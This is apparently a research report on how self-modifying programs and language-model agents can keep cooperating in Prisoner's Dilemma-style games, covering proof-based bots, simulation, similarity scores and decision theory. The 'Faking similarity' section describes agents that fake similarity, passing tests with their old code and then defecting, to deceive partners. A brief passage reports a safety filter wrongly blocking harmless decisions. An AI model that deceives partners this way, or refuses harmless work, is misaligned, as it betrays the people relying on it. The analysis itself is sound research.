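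A huge program can be easy to prove things about if a short routine decides its move in this game, since a proof about that routine is enough, while a much shorter program may be harder if its move depends on an intricate calculation. The worst case is an agent whose behaviour has no readable explanation, and Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, about which it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything. If a FairBot replaced itself with such a network, its old partner would defect against it, even if the network would have cooperated whenever its partner did. Any agent that stands to gain from cooperating with proof-based partners therefore has a reason to remain easy to prove things about, which may limit how it improves itself.

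### Running the opponent

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to do without proofs. The program, ε-grounded FairBot, uses a small probability ε:

```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the opponent against this program and copy its move
```

When two of these programs meet, the first will probably run the second, which will probably run another copy of the first, and so on. But each run has a probability ε of cooperating immediately. When one does, the run above it copies the move, and cooperation passes back up the chain. The chain halts with probability 1 and contains 1/ε runs on average, counting the outermost program. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20 runs, 19 of which are simulations.

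Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the earlier rounds are only simulated. Any two-player strategy that responds to the opponent's last move can become a program for a single game in the same way, and the program is exactly as exploitable as the original strategy.

The opponent has no reason to defect if ε is small enough. An opponent that always defects gets 3 when the simulating program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, so it expects

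3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

Cooperating earns the opponent 2 points, which is better when ε is less than 1/2. If the opponent defects with probability *d*, the simulating program defects with probability (1 − ε)*d*, and the opponent's expected payoff is 2 − *d*(1 − 2ε). The opponent's loss, compared with always cooperating, is therefore proportional to how often it defects. With ε at 0.05, it loses 0.9 of a point if it always defects and 0.09 if it defects a tenth of the time. If an upgrade makes an agent slightly less reliable, its simulating partner will cooperate slightly less often, whereas a CliqueBot would stop cooperating altogether.

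The program can still be exploited slightly. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it averages 1 − ε points against it, a little below the 1 point it would get by defecting. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of runs. Filan thought such long repetition was wasteful. Oesterheld replied that a program could first check whether each run merely copies the one below it and, if so, skip the repetition.

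The simulating program doesn't need to analyze its opponent, so it can handle a neural network that FairBot can't. The network can't cooperate in a simulation and then defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both. But the partner must be able to run the network. Program games don't penalize players for computing time, but outside them, an improved agent may use more computing power than its old partner has, and the partner then can't simulate it. The old partner's limits therefore still matter, though the relevant limit is now its computing power rather than its ability to find proofs.

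### Which designs cooperate with one another

An agent may also switch from proof search to simulation, or the reverse. The four compatible designs that Oesterheld examined are FairBot, PrudentBot, the simulating program and a variant of FairBot that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell proposed in 2022. The variant cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". Against an identical copy, the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem, because both halves of the sentence describe the same move.

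FairBot and the simulating program cooperate for a similar reason to two FairBots. If PA proves that the simulating program will cooperate, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program is certain to cooperate, since it either does so outright or copies FairBot. PA therefore proves that if the simulating program's cooperation is provable in PA, the program will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the program will cooperate, so FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

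PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, but the simulating program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore adjusts PrudentBot to require only that its opponent provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, PrudentBot and the simulating program cooperate. If PrudentBot requires certain defection, it defects against the simulating program, which then cooperates only with probability ε. With ε at 0.05, this slightly too strict upgrade gives PrudentBot 1.1 and its partner 0.95, whereas FairBot and the same partner would get 2 each.

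If θ is at most 1 − ε, any pair of the four designs is also a program equilibrium. Oesterheld's result holds for ε up to 2/3 because the payoffs in his game are 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for one-sided defection. With the payoffs used here, the limit is 1/2.

The table applies these results to a FairBot that uses PA and then changes itself while its partner stays the same. It assumes that the searches have no length limit, that PrudentBot uses PA+1 for its DefectBot test, and that θ is at most 1 − ε.

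| New version of the FairBot | FairBot partner | PrudentBot partner | Simulating partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten code with provably identical moves | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| FairBot using PA+1 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Simulating program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Opaque network that is willing to cooperate | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

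### Simulation with three or more players

The simple simulating program works well in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, but Cooper and colleagues show that it may never halt in larger games. With three players, a program has to simulate both of the others, so each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. When ε is below 1/2, this average is more than one, and the runs can multiply faster than they stop.

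Their solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program finds the first number below ε, whose position determines which round of an imaginary repeated game the program is in. It then simulates everyone, including itself, in the earlier rounds by removing numbers from the front of the sequence. Since all the simulations use the same numbers, they all stop at the same point. This lets simulating programs sustain essentially any payoffs that give every player more than the others could limit that player to, as Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can.

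The arrangement tolerates changes to a program that leave its output the same, but the agents have to agree on more than before. If they use slightly different values of ε, their programs still halt, but the correspondence with a repeated game no longer holds. An agent that switches to another source of random numbers no longer simulates the same imaginary game as its partners.

The programs in the proof punish any player that reads private random numbers, even if the numbers don't affect its moves. They can't punish only the players whose moves depend on the numbers, because no algorithm can always tell whether a program's output depends on them. An improved agent that adopted a faster, randomised method of calculation could therefore lose its partners' cooperation without changing any of its moves.

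Without shared random numbers, programs cannot reach some cooperative outcomes. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14, and the others get nothing. The others can hold a defector to 9, but only if both hire a lawyer. Suppose one pirate defects with probability 3/4, using private random numbers. The other two run separate simulations, so each detects the defection at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does. If each hires a lawyer after detecting it, both do so only 9/16 of the time. The defector then averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 from cooperating.

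This problem doesn't arise in games where each player's move adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff. In general, though, Cooper and colleagues prove that programs relying only on simulation can't reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria without shared random numbers. Exactly which equilibria they can reach is an open question.

### Language models as readers of programs

People have found it hard to write programs that understand each other. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Programs that tried to analyze their opponents did so badly that the top three finishers were ones that ignored the code and played at random. Language models offer another way to read an opponent, by judgement instead of proof.

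Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior from its code when the names in the code are changed. They gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. In one version, they removed the comments but kept the original names. In another, they also replaced every class, function and variable name with a meaningless string. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time with the original names and 84.2% with the meaningless ones. A weaker model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, fell from 68.5% to 49.8% when it had to answer without first writing out its reasoning.

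A good reader can therefore recognise most strategies after thorough rewording that would defeat CliqueBot. But o4-mini still misjudged about one program in eight before any renaming, and a FairBot with a valid proof would never make that mistake. The task was also easier than FairBot's, since the models didn't have to predict how a strategy would treat a program that was itself trying to predict the strategy.

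In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pairing had ten runs of ten stages. At every stage, the agents saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote new programs that could read each other's current code while playing. The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still responded to each other by rewriting their programs between stages, and only 9.9% of the later programs showed no link to the opponent's previous one.

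In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Such a program responds to its partner's moves, so the partner's new code matters only if it changes how the partner plays. This is a sensible way to deal with partners that keep changing, but it requires several rounds to observe them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether agents that rewrite themselves could cooperate in a single game.

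Glass tested single decisions, using strategies written in plain English. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of money equally with the recipient or takes all of it, and a language model decides which by reading both players' strategies. Glass paired nine strategies in every combination, including with themselves, for a total of 81 decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced it, 79 of the 81 stayed the same, and with Claude Fable 5, 78 did. Upgrading the model that reads the strategies therefore preserved nearly all the cooperation. A safety filter unexpectedly blocked eight of Claude Fable 5's decisions about a harmless strategy, and another model had to make them.

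One of the strategies, Mirror, shares with a recipient only if the recipient would share with it. When two such strategies meet, mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with their wording. Two FairBots seem at first to present the same ambiguity, but Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. With Mirror, the judging model has to choose the outcome. It chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the model and not to the strategies. A different judging model might choose otherwise, even if neither player had changed.

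The tournament also contains a close parallel to FairBot's upgrade to PrudentBot. As dictators, Mirror and another strategy, Conditional cooperator, differed only in that Conditional cooperator took everything from the unconditional sharer. This gained it about 0.68 points, but it lost about 3.43 because a third strategy, Chivalry, refuses to share with anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Mirror finished first with 59.06 points, and Conditional cooperator came fourth with 56.30. The judging models gave somewhat different verdicts on how Chivalry and Conditional cooperator should treat each other, so the size of the penalty depends partly on which model judges the strategies.

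## Agents that cooperate with those similar enough to themselves

CliqueBot defects against a partner whose code differs from its own by one comment, and FairBot defects if it can't prove anything about its partner. A more forgiving agent could estimate how similar a partner is to itself and cooperate if the partner is similar enough. A partner could then make one small improvement to itself without losing the agent's cooperation, though it might lose it after a long series of improvements.

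### How much similarity is enough

Ilan Fischer's theory of subjective expected relative similarity, from 2009, gives a rule for players who have to guess how alike they are. Let *p* be a player's estimate of the probability that the other player will make the same choice. Call the payoffs *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting alone and *S* for cooperating alone. The player expects *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* from cooperating and *pP* + (1 − *p*)*T* from defecting, so cooperating is better when

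*p* > (*T* − *S*) / (*T* − *S* + *R* − *P*).

With the payoffs used here, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 3/4, the same as for an evidential decision theorist.

The threshold also follows from the game's payoffs. A player always gives up 1 point by cooperating, and gains 2 points if the other player cooperates. So cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when the player cooperates than when it defects. If *p* is 3/4, the two probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, and the difference is exactly 50 percentage points.

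People's choices roughly fit the rule. In an experiment reported in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, people cooperated 73.6% of the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a threshold of 0.61, and 43.5% of the time in one with a threshold of 0.83. But defecting is also more tempting when the threshold is higher, so many other theories would predict the same result.

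### Five upgrades and a sixth

In another example invented for this report, an agent starts as an exact copy of its partner, so *p* is 1. The agent then upgrades itself repeatedly while the partner stays the same, and each upgrade multiplies *p* by 0.95.

| Upgrades | *p* | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 1.71 | 1.29 |
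| 5 | 0.774 | 1.55 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 0.735 | 1.47 | 1.53 |

An agent and its original still cooperate after five upgrades but not after the sixth, even though the sixth is no bigger than the others. If *p* depends only on how many upgrades separate two versions, version 10 will cooperate with version 5, and version 5 with version 0, but version 10 and version 0 will defect against each other. A population could keep improving indefinitely without losing cooperation as long as its oldest and newest members stayed within five versions of each other. CliqueBots can't do this, because no two different versions cooperate.

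Cooperation survives more upgrades when the stakes are higher. If the payoff were 5 for mutual cooperation and 6 for lone defection, the threshold would be 0.6, and cooperation would last until the tenth upgrade.

The example is unrealistic in one respect. If *p* kept shrinking towards zero, the two agents would almost always make opposite choices, whereas the choices of agents that drift apart should become unrelated. We could instead suppose that the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability *b*, and otherwise decides independently. The agent's cooperation then raises the probability that the partner cooperates by *b*, so the threshold for *b* is 1/2. If each upgrade multiplies *b* by 0.95, cooperation ends with the fourteenth upgrade.

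Following the rule can also make the agents' estimates of *p* wrong. If two agents follow it and agree that *p* is 0.7, both will defect, so they were certain to make the same choice. If the original instead puts *p* at 0.76 and the improved agent puts it at 0.74, the original cooperates, the improved agent defects, and the original gets 0. A proper model's measure of similarity has to include the agents' rules for responding to it.

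### A game in which players see only how different they are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022), published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, models this kind of cooperation. Two people or organisations each submit a policy to play a game for them. The policies can't read each other, but each receives a single, possibly noisy number that measures how different they are, and chooses its move based on that number.

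A policy *π* maps a number to a move or a random mixture of moves. A function diff takes both policies and returns a number for each player, (*d*₁, *d*₂) = diff(*π*₁, *π*₂). Player *i*'s payoff is the expected value of *u*ᵢ(*π*₁(*d*₁), *π*₂(*d*₂)), where *u*ᵢ is that player's payoff function in the ordinary game. As in a program game, even a causal decision theorist can have a reason to submit a cooperative policy.

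The simplest useful policies cooperate if the reading is at most some threshold *θ* and defect otherwise. Since these policies differ only in their thresholds, a natural reading is |*θ*₁ − *θ*₂| + *Z*, where *Z* is random noise drawn separately for each player. Suppose *Z* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If Row submits a threshold of 1/2 and Column submits 3/4, each gets a reading of 1/4 + *Z*, so Row cooperates with probability 1/4 and Column with probability 1/2.

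If both submit a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Suppose Row then lowers its threshold to 1 − Δ. Row's reading rises by Δ while its threshold falls by Δ, so it defects with probability 2Δ. Column's threshold hasn't changed, so it defects with probability Δ. With the standard payoffs, Row gains 1 point for each of its own defections and loses 2 for each of Column's, so on average it gains 2Δ, loses 2Δ and breaks even. If the reward for mutual cooperation were any larger, Row would lose points by making the change.

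An upgrade that accidentally moved the threshold from 1 to 0.9 would therefore not lower the upgraded agent's score. The agent would cooperate 80% of the time and its partner 90%, so cooperation wouldn't collapse. The agent would still get 2 points, but its partner's score would fall to 1.7.

With this noise, two threshold policies are in equilibrium if both always defect, or if they have the same threshold above 0 and no higher than 1. For example, two policies with a threshold of 1/2 are in equilibrium, although they cooperate only half the time. More noise makes no difference, because the players can raise their thresholds in proportion. The shape of the noise does matter. If it follows a bell curve, the shared threshold can't be above the curve's peak, so with the standard payoffs even two identical policies cooperate at most half the time.

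### Which outcomes similarity can support

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, the players can reach the same outcomes that Tennenholtz obtained by letting programs read each other in full. The proof needs a measure with only two values, 0 if both players have submitted the intended policies and 1 otherwise, which is very close to CliqueBot's test. These outcomes can be unequal. For example, Row can always cooperate while Column defects a third of the time, which gives Row a payoff of 1.33 and Column 2.33.

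More natural measures of similarity rule out such deals if each player's move adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. The measure must treat the players symmetrically, and no policy may count as more similar to another than an exact copy does. A player must also be able to make any move while appearing as different as possible from the other player. Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium, unless another equilibrium is better for both. Roughly, this is because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

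A game is symmetric only if both players read their similarity equally accurately. Suppose their policies are identical, but a tenth of the time Column wrongly sees a large difference and defects. Row, whose readings are accurate, still does best to cooperate. On average, Row gets 1.8 points and Column gets 2.1. Column would lose 0.1 points if its readings became accurate too.

### Training networks to cooperate

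The same authors tested whether neural networks could learn these policies. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is a single move that a network can easily find by chance. They made cooperation harder to learn by having each player output a function with ten inputs and three outputs. The closer this function was to one target function, the more it counted as cooperating, and the closer it was to another, the more it counted as defecting. Each player scored −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. Each network had about 9,000 parameters and received a noisy measure of how far its outputs were from the other network's on a set of test inputs.

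The two networks took turns training, each to score better against the other's current version. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating with similar partners improves a network's score only if the partner does the same, so neither network could gain by starting first.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks, a method they called "Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random". The resulting policies cooperated at low readings and moved towards defection as the readings rose. When the networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation,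 and the players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

The second stage matters most for a self-improving agent. Each network repeatedly modified itself for its own benefit, yet most pairs kept some of their cooperation through 1,000 turns. A change towards defection also made a network less like its partner, and the partner responded by cooperating less. But the networks had cooperated almost fully before this stage and soon learned to cooperate less. The result also depends on training the networks on payoffs that included the partner's response, which discouraged changes towards defection. An upgrade made for some other purpose would not be discouraged in this way.

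The pretraining may also fail in other settings, because a network that has learned to tell copies from random networks might not recognise a well-trained opponent that is similar to it but uncooperative.

### Giving language models a similarity score

More recent work has used language models, which can understand a statement about similarity without special training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points and stated how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%. The researchers collected ten decisions at each similarity level.

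Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and the older GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, but it always defected at 100%. In one explanation at 100%, it started from Hofstadter's premise that both players thought identically but concluded, like Lewis, that both would defect because defection was dominant.

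Most of the models that calculated an expected payoff treated the score as *b*, the probability that the other agent would make the same decision, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. The threshold for cooperating is then 50%, and when Gemini reasoned at length, it switched from defection to cooperation at about that score. The researchers also raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and then to 10, which lowers the threshold to 20% and then 10%. With these higher rewards, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma 4 almost always cooperated once the score reached a level somewhere between 10% and 30%.

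The models matched the theory less consistently in other settings. In a three-player game with the same 50% threshold, Gemini still cooperated at high rates when similarity was 60% or more, but DeepSeek never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. When the prompt described how different the agents were instead of how similar, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%. An improved agent that disclosed a 10% difference could therefore lose a partner that would have accepted 90% similarity.

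### Telling a model that it is playing itself

A model may be told who its opponent is without being given a similarity score. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a 20-round game. Each round, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a shared pot, which grows by 60% and is divided equally. In a two-player game, a player therefore gets back only 0.8 points for each point they contribute. The researchers told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they were playing themselves.

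Telling models that they were playing themselves changed their contributions by up to about 4 points, but not in a consistent direction. In the first experiment, models told to put the common good first contributed less when they thought they were playing themselves, and models told to be selfish contributed more. Llama 4 Maverick fitted neither pattern. After the researchers reworded the prompts, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 generally contributed less when they thought they were playing themselves, whatever their instructions. In a third experiment, four real copies of a model played together. Sonnet 4, when told to put the common good first, contributed up to 2.5 points more if it knew the other players were copies. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons in that experiment were statistically significant.

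*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, 2026) offers a reason why names have no stable effect. Across seven frontier models, a stranger whose choices were correlated with the model's own received as much cooperation as a correlated copy. If this holds generally, an upgraded model can keep its partners under a new name, but only if its choices stay correlated with theirs.

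Agents can also infer for themselves that their choices correlate with a partner's. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents built on large general-purpose models settle into stable cooperation when they plan carefully. In their theory, an agent is uncertain about its own decision procedure, so its leaning towards cooperation is evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too. The agents judge similarity from a record of earlier games. After an upgrade, this record is partly out of date because it shows the original agent's moves.

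### What the measure should count

An agent can rewrite almost all of its code without changing how it plays. It can also change a single number, such as lowering a threshold from 1 to 0, and never cooperate again. A similarity measure that counts changed lines would get both cases wrong. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues specify that the measure should compare how the policies make the decision at hand, but real agents may have to rely on something easier to measure.

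One possible measure of similarity is internal structure. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared how 23 open-weight language models represent the same texts internally. They then had the models play four cooperative games in all 276 pairings, including each model with itself. Pairs with more similar representations did better. In a word-guessing game, correct guesses rose by about 66% from the least similar pair to the most similar. But the players never saw the similarity scores, so they can't have cooperated because of them. Similar models may just associate the same words. Models from the same family tended to be more alike, but the least similar pair was two sizes of Gemma 3, so a shared origin doesn't guarantee similar internals.

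Another way to measure similarity is to give both agents the same questions and count how often they agree. Kundu and colleagues did this with five models, then had them play the Prisoner's Dilemma using the resulting scores. With scores from moral questions, the average payoff was 1.73, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation. With scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it was 1.02, because the models' answers differed so much. An agent that improved its knowledge would score as less similar to its original on such an exam, even if it played the game exactly as before.

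High agreement can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose two agents each defect 97.5% of the time, independently of each other. They make the same choice in about 95% of games, which looks like more than enough similarity. But neither one's cooperation makes the other's more likely, so *b* is zero and cooperating loses a point. The agent needs to know whether its partner would also have chosen differently in the cases where the agent did, and a long record of mutual defection contains almost no such cases.

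The language models in Kundu and colleagues' experiments distinguished poorly between these cases, responding in much the same way whatever the source of a score. Some scores supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%.

### Faking similarity

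Fabricated scores can induce cooperation just as meaningless ones can. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues consider a version of their game in which players may tamper with the readings, sometimes resetting them to zero. Suppose a partner sees the true difference with probability *q* and otherwise sees a difference of zero. An impostor that always defects gets 1 when the partner sees the truth and 3 when it doesn't, for an average of 3 − 2*q*. Honest cooperation yields 2, so faking does better if it succeeds more than half the time.

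An impostor might be able to win cooperation just by sounding similar to the agent judging it. Kundu and colleagues also asked models to judge their similarity to another model from its answers, its explanations or both. Most of the variation in these scores came from which model was judging, and much less came from which model was being judged. Models tended to see themselves as similar when they read each other's explanations. On a personality test, scores from the explanations alone led to an average payoff of 1.80, compared with 1.40 for scores from the answers alone.

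An improved agent may still have its original's code, which would make it unusually easy to fake similarity to the original. It could use that code to answer every test question, score 100%, and then play the game by its new policy. This fails only if the agent can't tell the test from the game, as when the simulating program from the previous section runs its opponent.

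## An agent that changes its decision theory or becomes able to predict its partner

An agent may also improve how it reasons about others, either by adopting a decision theory that it expects to bring higher payoffs or by gaining enough computing power to work out a partner's move before making its own. Neither change has to affect the agent's goals. But some partners cooperate only because they can predict how the agent will choose, and both changes alter what they would predict. Theorists usually test such changes on Newcomb's problem, the puzzle about a predictor and two boxes that Lewis compared with the Prisoner's Dilemma.

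### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or also take a transparent box holding $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing, and nothing if it foresaw two-boxing.

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the opaque box's contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

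*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes how a causal reasoner decides. It draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links between its action and the action's causes, sets the action, and follows the effects forward. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's earlier state of mind causes both the prediction and the choice, so cutting those links removes the only connection between the prediction and the choice.

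Philosophers remain divided over Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* cites a 2014 survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured two-boxing and 20% one-boxing. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to two-box. Two-boxers admit that one-boxers usually end up richer, but say this is because the predictor gave them a better pair of options. On the other side, Leslie (1991) imagines having an exact double in a matching half of the universe. Leslie can make certain that the double throws a stone by throwing one first-hand. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causing for getting things done.

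Even a causal reasoner may take one box if it thinks it might be the predictor's simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives the calculation for an agent that assigns this a 50% probability. One-boxing in the simulation puts $1 million in the real agent's box, while one-boxing in reality costs $1,000, so the expected gain from one-boxing is $499,500. This reasoning requires the simulated agent to care about the real agent's money. An upgrade could also remove this reason to one-box. If the improved agent knows that it is too large for the predictor's computer to run, it can conclude that it is the real agent and take both boxes.

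### Choosing as one would have committed to choose

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that the agent will see it and still leave the thousand. An evidential reasoner that sees the million learns nothing more about the boxes' contents from its own choice, so it takes both boxes, as a causal reasoner does. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives average winnings of $11,000 for either agent. An agent that had committed beforehand to leaving the thousand would almost always get the million.

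An updateless agent acts as if it had made that commitment. It follows the policy, or rule for responding to observations, that would have looked best before it observed anything. Wei Dai set out the first such theory, updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009).

Soares and Fallenstein use two blackmail stories to show what this protects against. In both, an agent manages a large fortune, and an honest researcher can predict the agent perfectly from its source code.

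In the first story, the agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher knows whether the scandal is real, and writes to ask for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The letter explains this policy. An evidential reasoner treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal, so it pays. Such agents lose $100.2 million on average, while agents that refuse lose only $0.6 million, the average cost of real scandals. A causal agent that switched to evidential decision theory to win at Newcomb's problem would therefore become easy to exploit here.

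In the second story, the causal reasoner loses money. The researcher can release a virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only if sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a causal agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An updateless agent would refuse to pay, so the researcher doesn't release it.

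An updateless agent will sometimes accept a certain loss. Oesterheld describes a predictor that tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. An updateless agent that has already seen tails still hands over the $100, although it will get nothing back.

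Updatelessness alone won't make a causal reasoner cooperate with its twin. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes, an agent in a simple simultaneous game observes nothing before it moves, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing a move. To cooperate, the agent would also have to account for both players running the same algorithm, and nobody has a fully satisfactory way to do this. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the inventors of one such theory never explain how to calculate what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output from the one it actually gives.

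### A causal agent that rewrites itself

An agent that uses causal decision theory has a good reason to abandon it if it expects to face a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein imagine such an agent that is about to be copied and will then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. If it does nothing, both will defect and get 1 each. If it rewrites itself before the copying so that it will cooperate with the copy, the copy inherits the change and both get 2. The rewrite causes the copy to cooperate, so even a causal reasoner counts that benefit when deciding whether to rewrite itself.

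If the agent misses this chance to rewrite itself and gets another just after the copying, it declines, because each copy now regards the other's decision about rewriting as independent of its own. Both copies then defect. The agent wants the same thing both times, but after the copying its choice no longer affects the other copy.

The agent can adopt one general rule instead of preparing for each such game separately. In any later situation, it does what it would have committed to at the moment of the rewrite. Theorists call the resulting agent "Son of CDT", after causal decision theory.

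Suppose the agent rewrites itself at 9:00. In the afternoon, two perfect predictors each offer it Newcomb's problem. One scanned its code at 8:00 and the other at 10:00. The early predictor could work out from the old code that the agent would rewrite itself, and what the new version would be.

At 9:00, the agent considers two possible new versions of itself. The first takes one box from every predictor. The second takes one box only if the prediction depends causally on the rewrite, and otherwise takes both. The two do equally well against the later predictor, which will see a one-boxer and fill the box. The early predictor has already done its scan, so the rewrite can't affect whether its box is full. Whatever probability the agent assigns to that box being full, it expects the second version to get $1,000 more, so it chooses the second version. The early predictor foresaw this at 8:00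 and left the box empty. The agent gets $1,000 from the early predictor and $1,000,000 from the later one.

The agent knows that the early predictor foresaw its choice at 9:00, but it would choose the first version for that reason only if it were already a one-boxer, and then it wouldn't need to rewrite itself. The agent would do better if adding the exception for old scans cost more than the $1,000 it is worth, because it would then leave the exception out. The early predictor would foresee this and fill the box, and the agent would get $1 million.

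Now suppose someone copied the agent at 8:00, and this twin has not rewritten itself. When the two play the Prisoner's Dilemma in the afternoon, the twin's move does not depend on the rewrite, so the new version defects. The twin is still an ordinary causal decision theorist and defects too. They get 1 each, the same as they would have got without the rewrite.

The outcome would be the same if the twin had rewritten itself in the same way at 9:00. Neither rewrite caused the other, so each new version treats the other as an exception and defects, even though their code is the same. CliqueBots in this position would cooperate, because a CliqueBot compares source code and ignores where it came from.

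| The rewritten agent meets | Does the other's choice depend causally on the rewrite? | The agent's choice | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictor that scanned it at 8:00 | No | Takes both boxes | $1,000 |
| A predictor that scanned it at 10:00 | Yes | Takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| A twin copied at 8:00 that has not rewritten itself | No | Defects | 1 point |
| A twin copied at 8:00 that rewrote itself separately | No | Defects | 1 point |
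| A copy made at 10:00 | Yes | Cooperates | 2 points |

### Why the time of the prediction doesn't matter

The new version's choice depends on whether the rewrite affected the prediction, not on when the prediction was made. If a third predictor decides at noon using only the 8:00 scan, the rewrite hasn't affected its prediction, so the agent takes both boxes, even though the prediction came three hours after the rewrite. If someone telephones this predictor at 11:00 and describes the new version, the prediction does depend on the rewrite, and the agent takes one box.

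An old partner can therefore win the new version's cooperation by inspecting it again. Further self-improvement won't have the same effect. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any agents that Son of CDT creates will keep the same cut-off, the moment when the original causal agent wrote the first Son of CDT. If a partner has only the old code, its information will still date from before the cut-off, however many upgrades follow.

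This can hurt the agent as well as its partners. In a third blackmail story from Soares and Fallenstein, the researcher with the virus has stolen the agent's original code, and the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to attack. If it were the kind of agent that would now rewrite itself to refuse all demands, the researcher would see this in the old code and not attack. But a causal agent reasons that it can't influence what the researcher finds in that code, and if the attack is coming anyway, it would rather be free to pay. So it declines the rewrite. If it is certain that the researcher's model of it would also decline, it would even spend up to $49 million to avoid having the change imposed on it.

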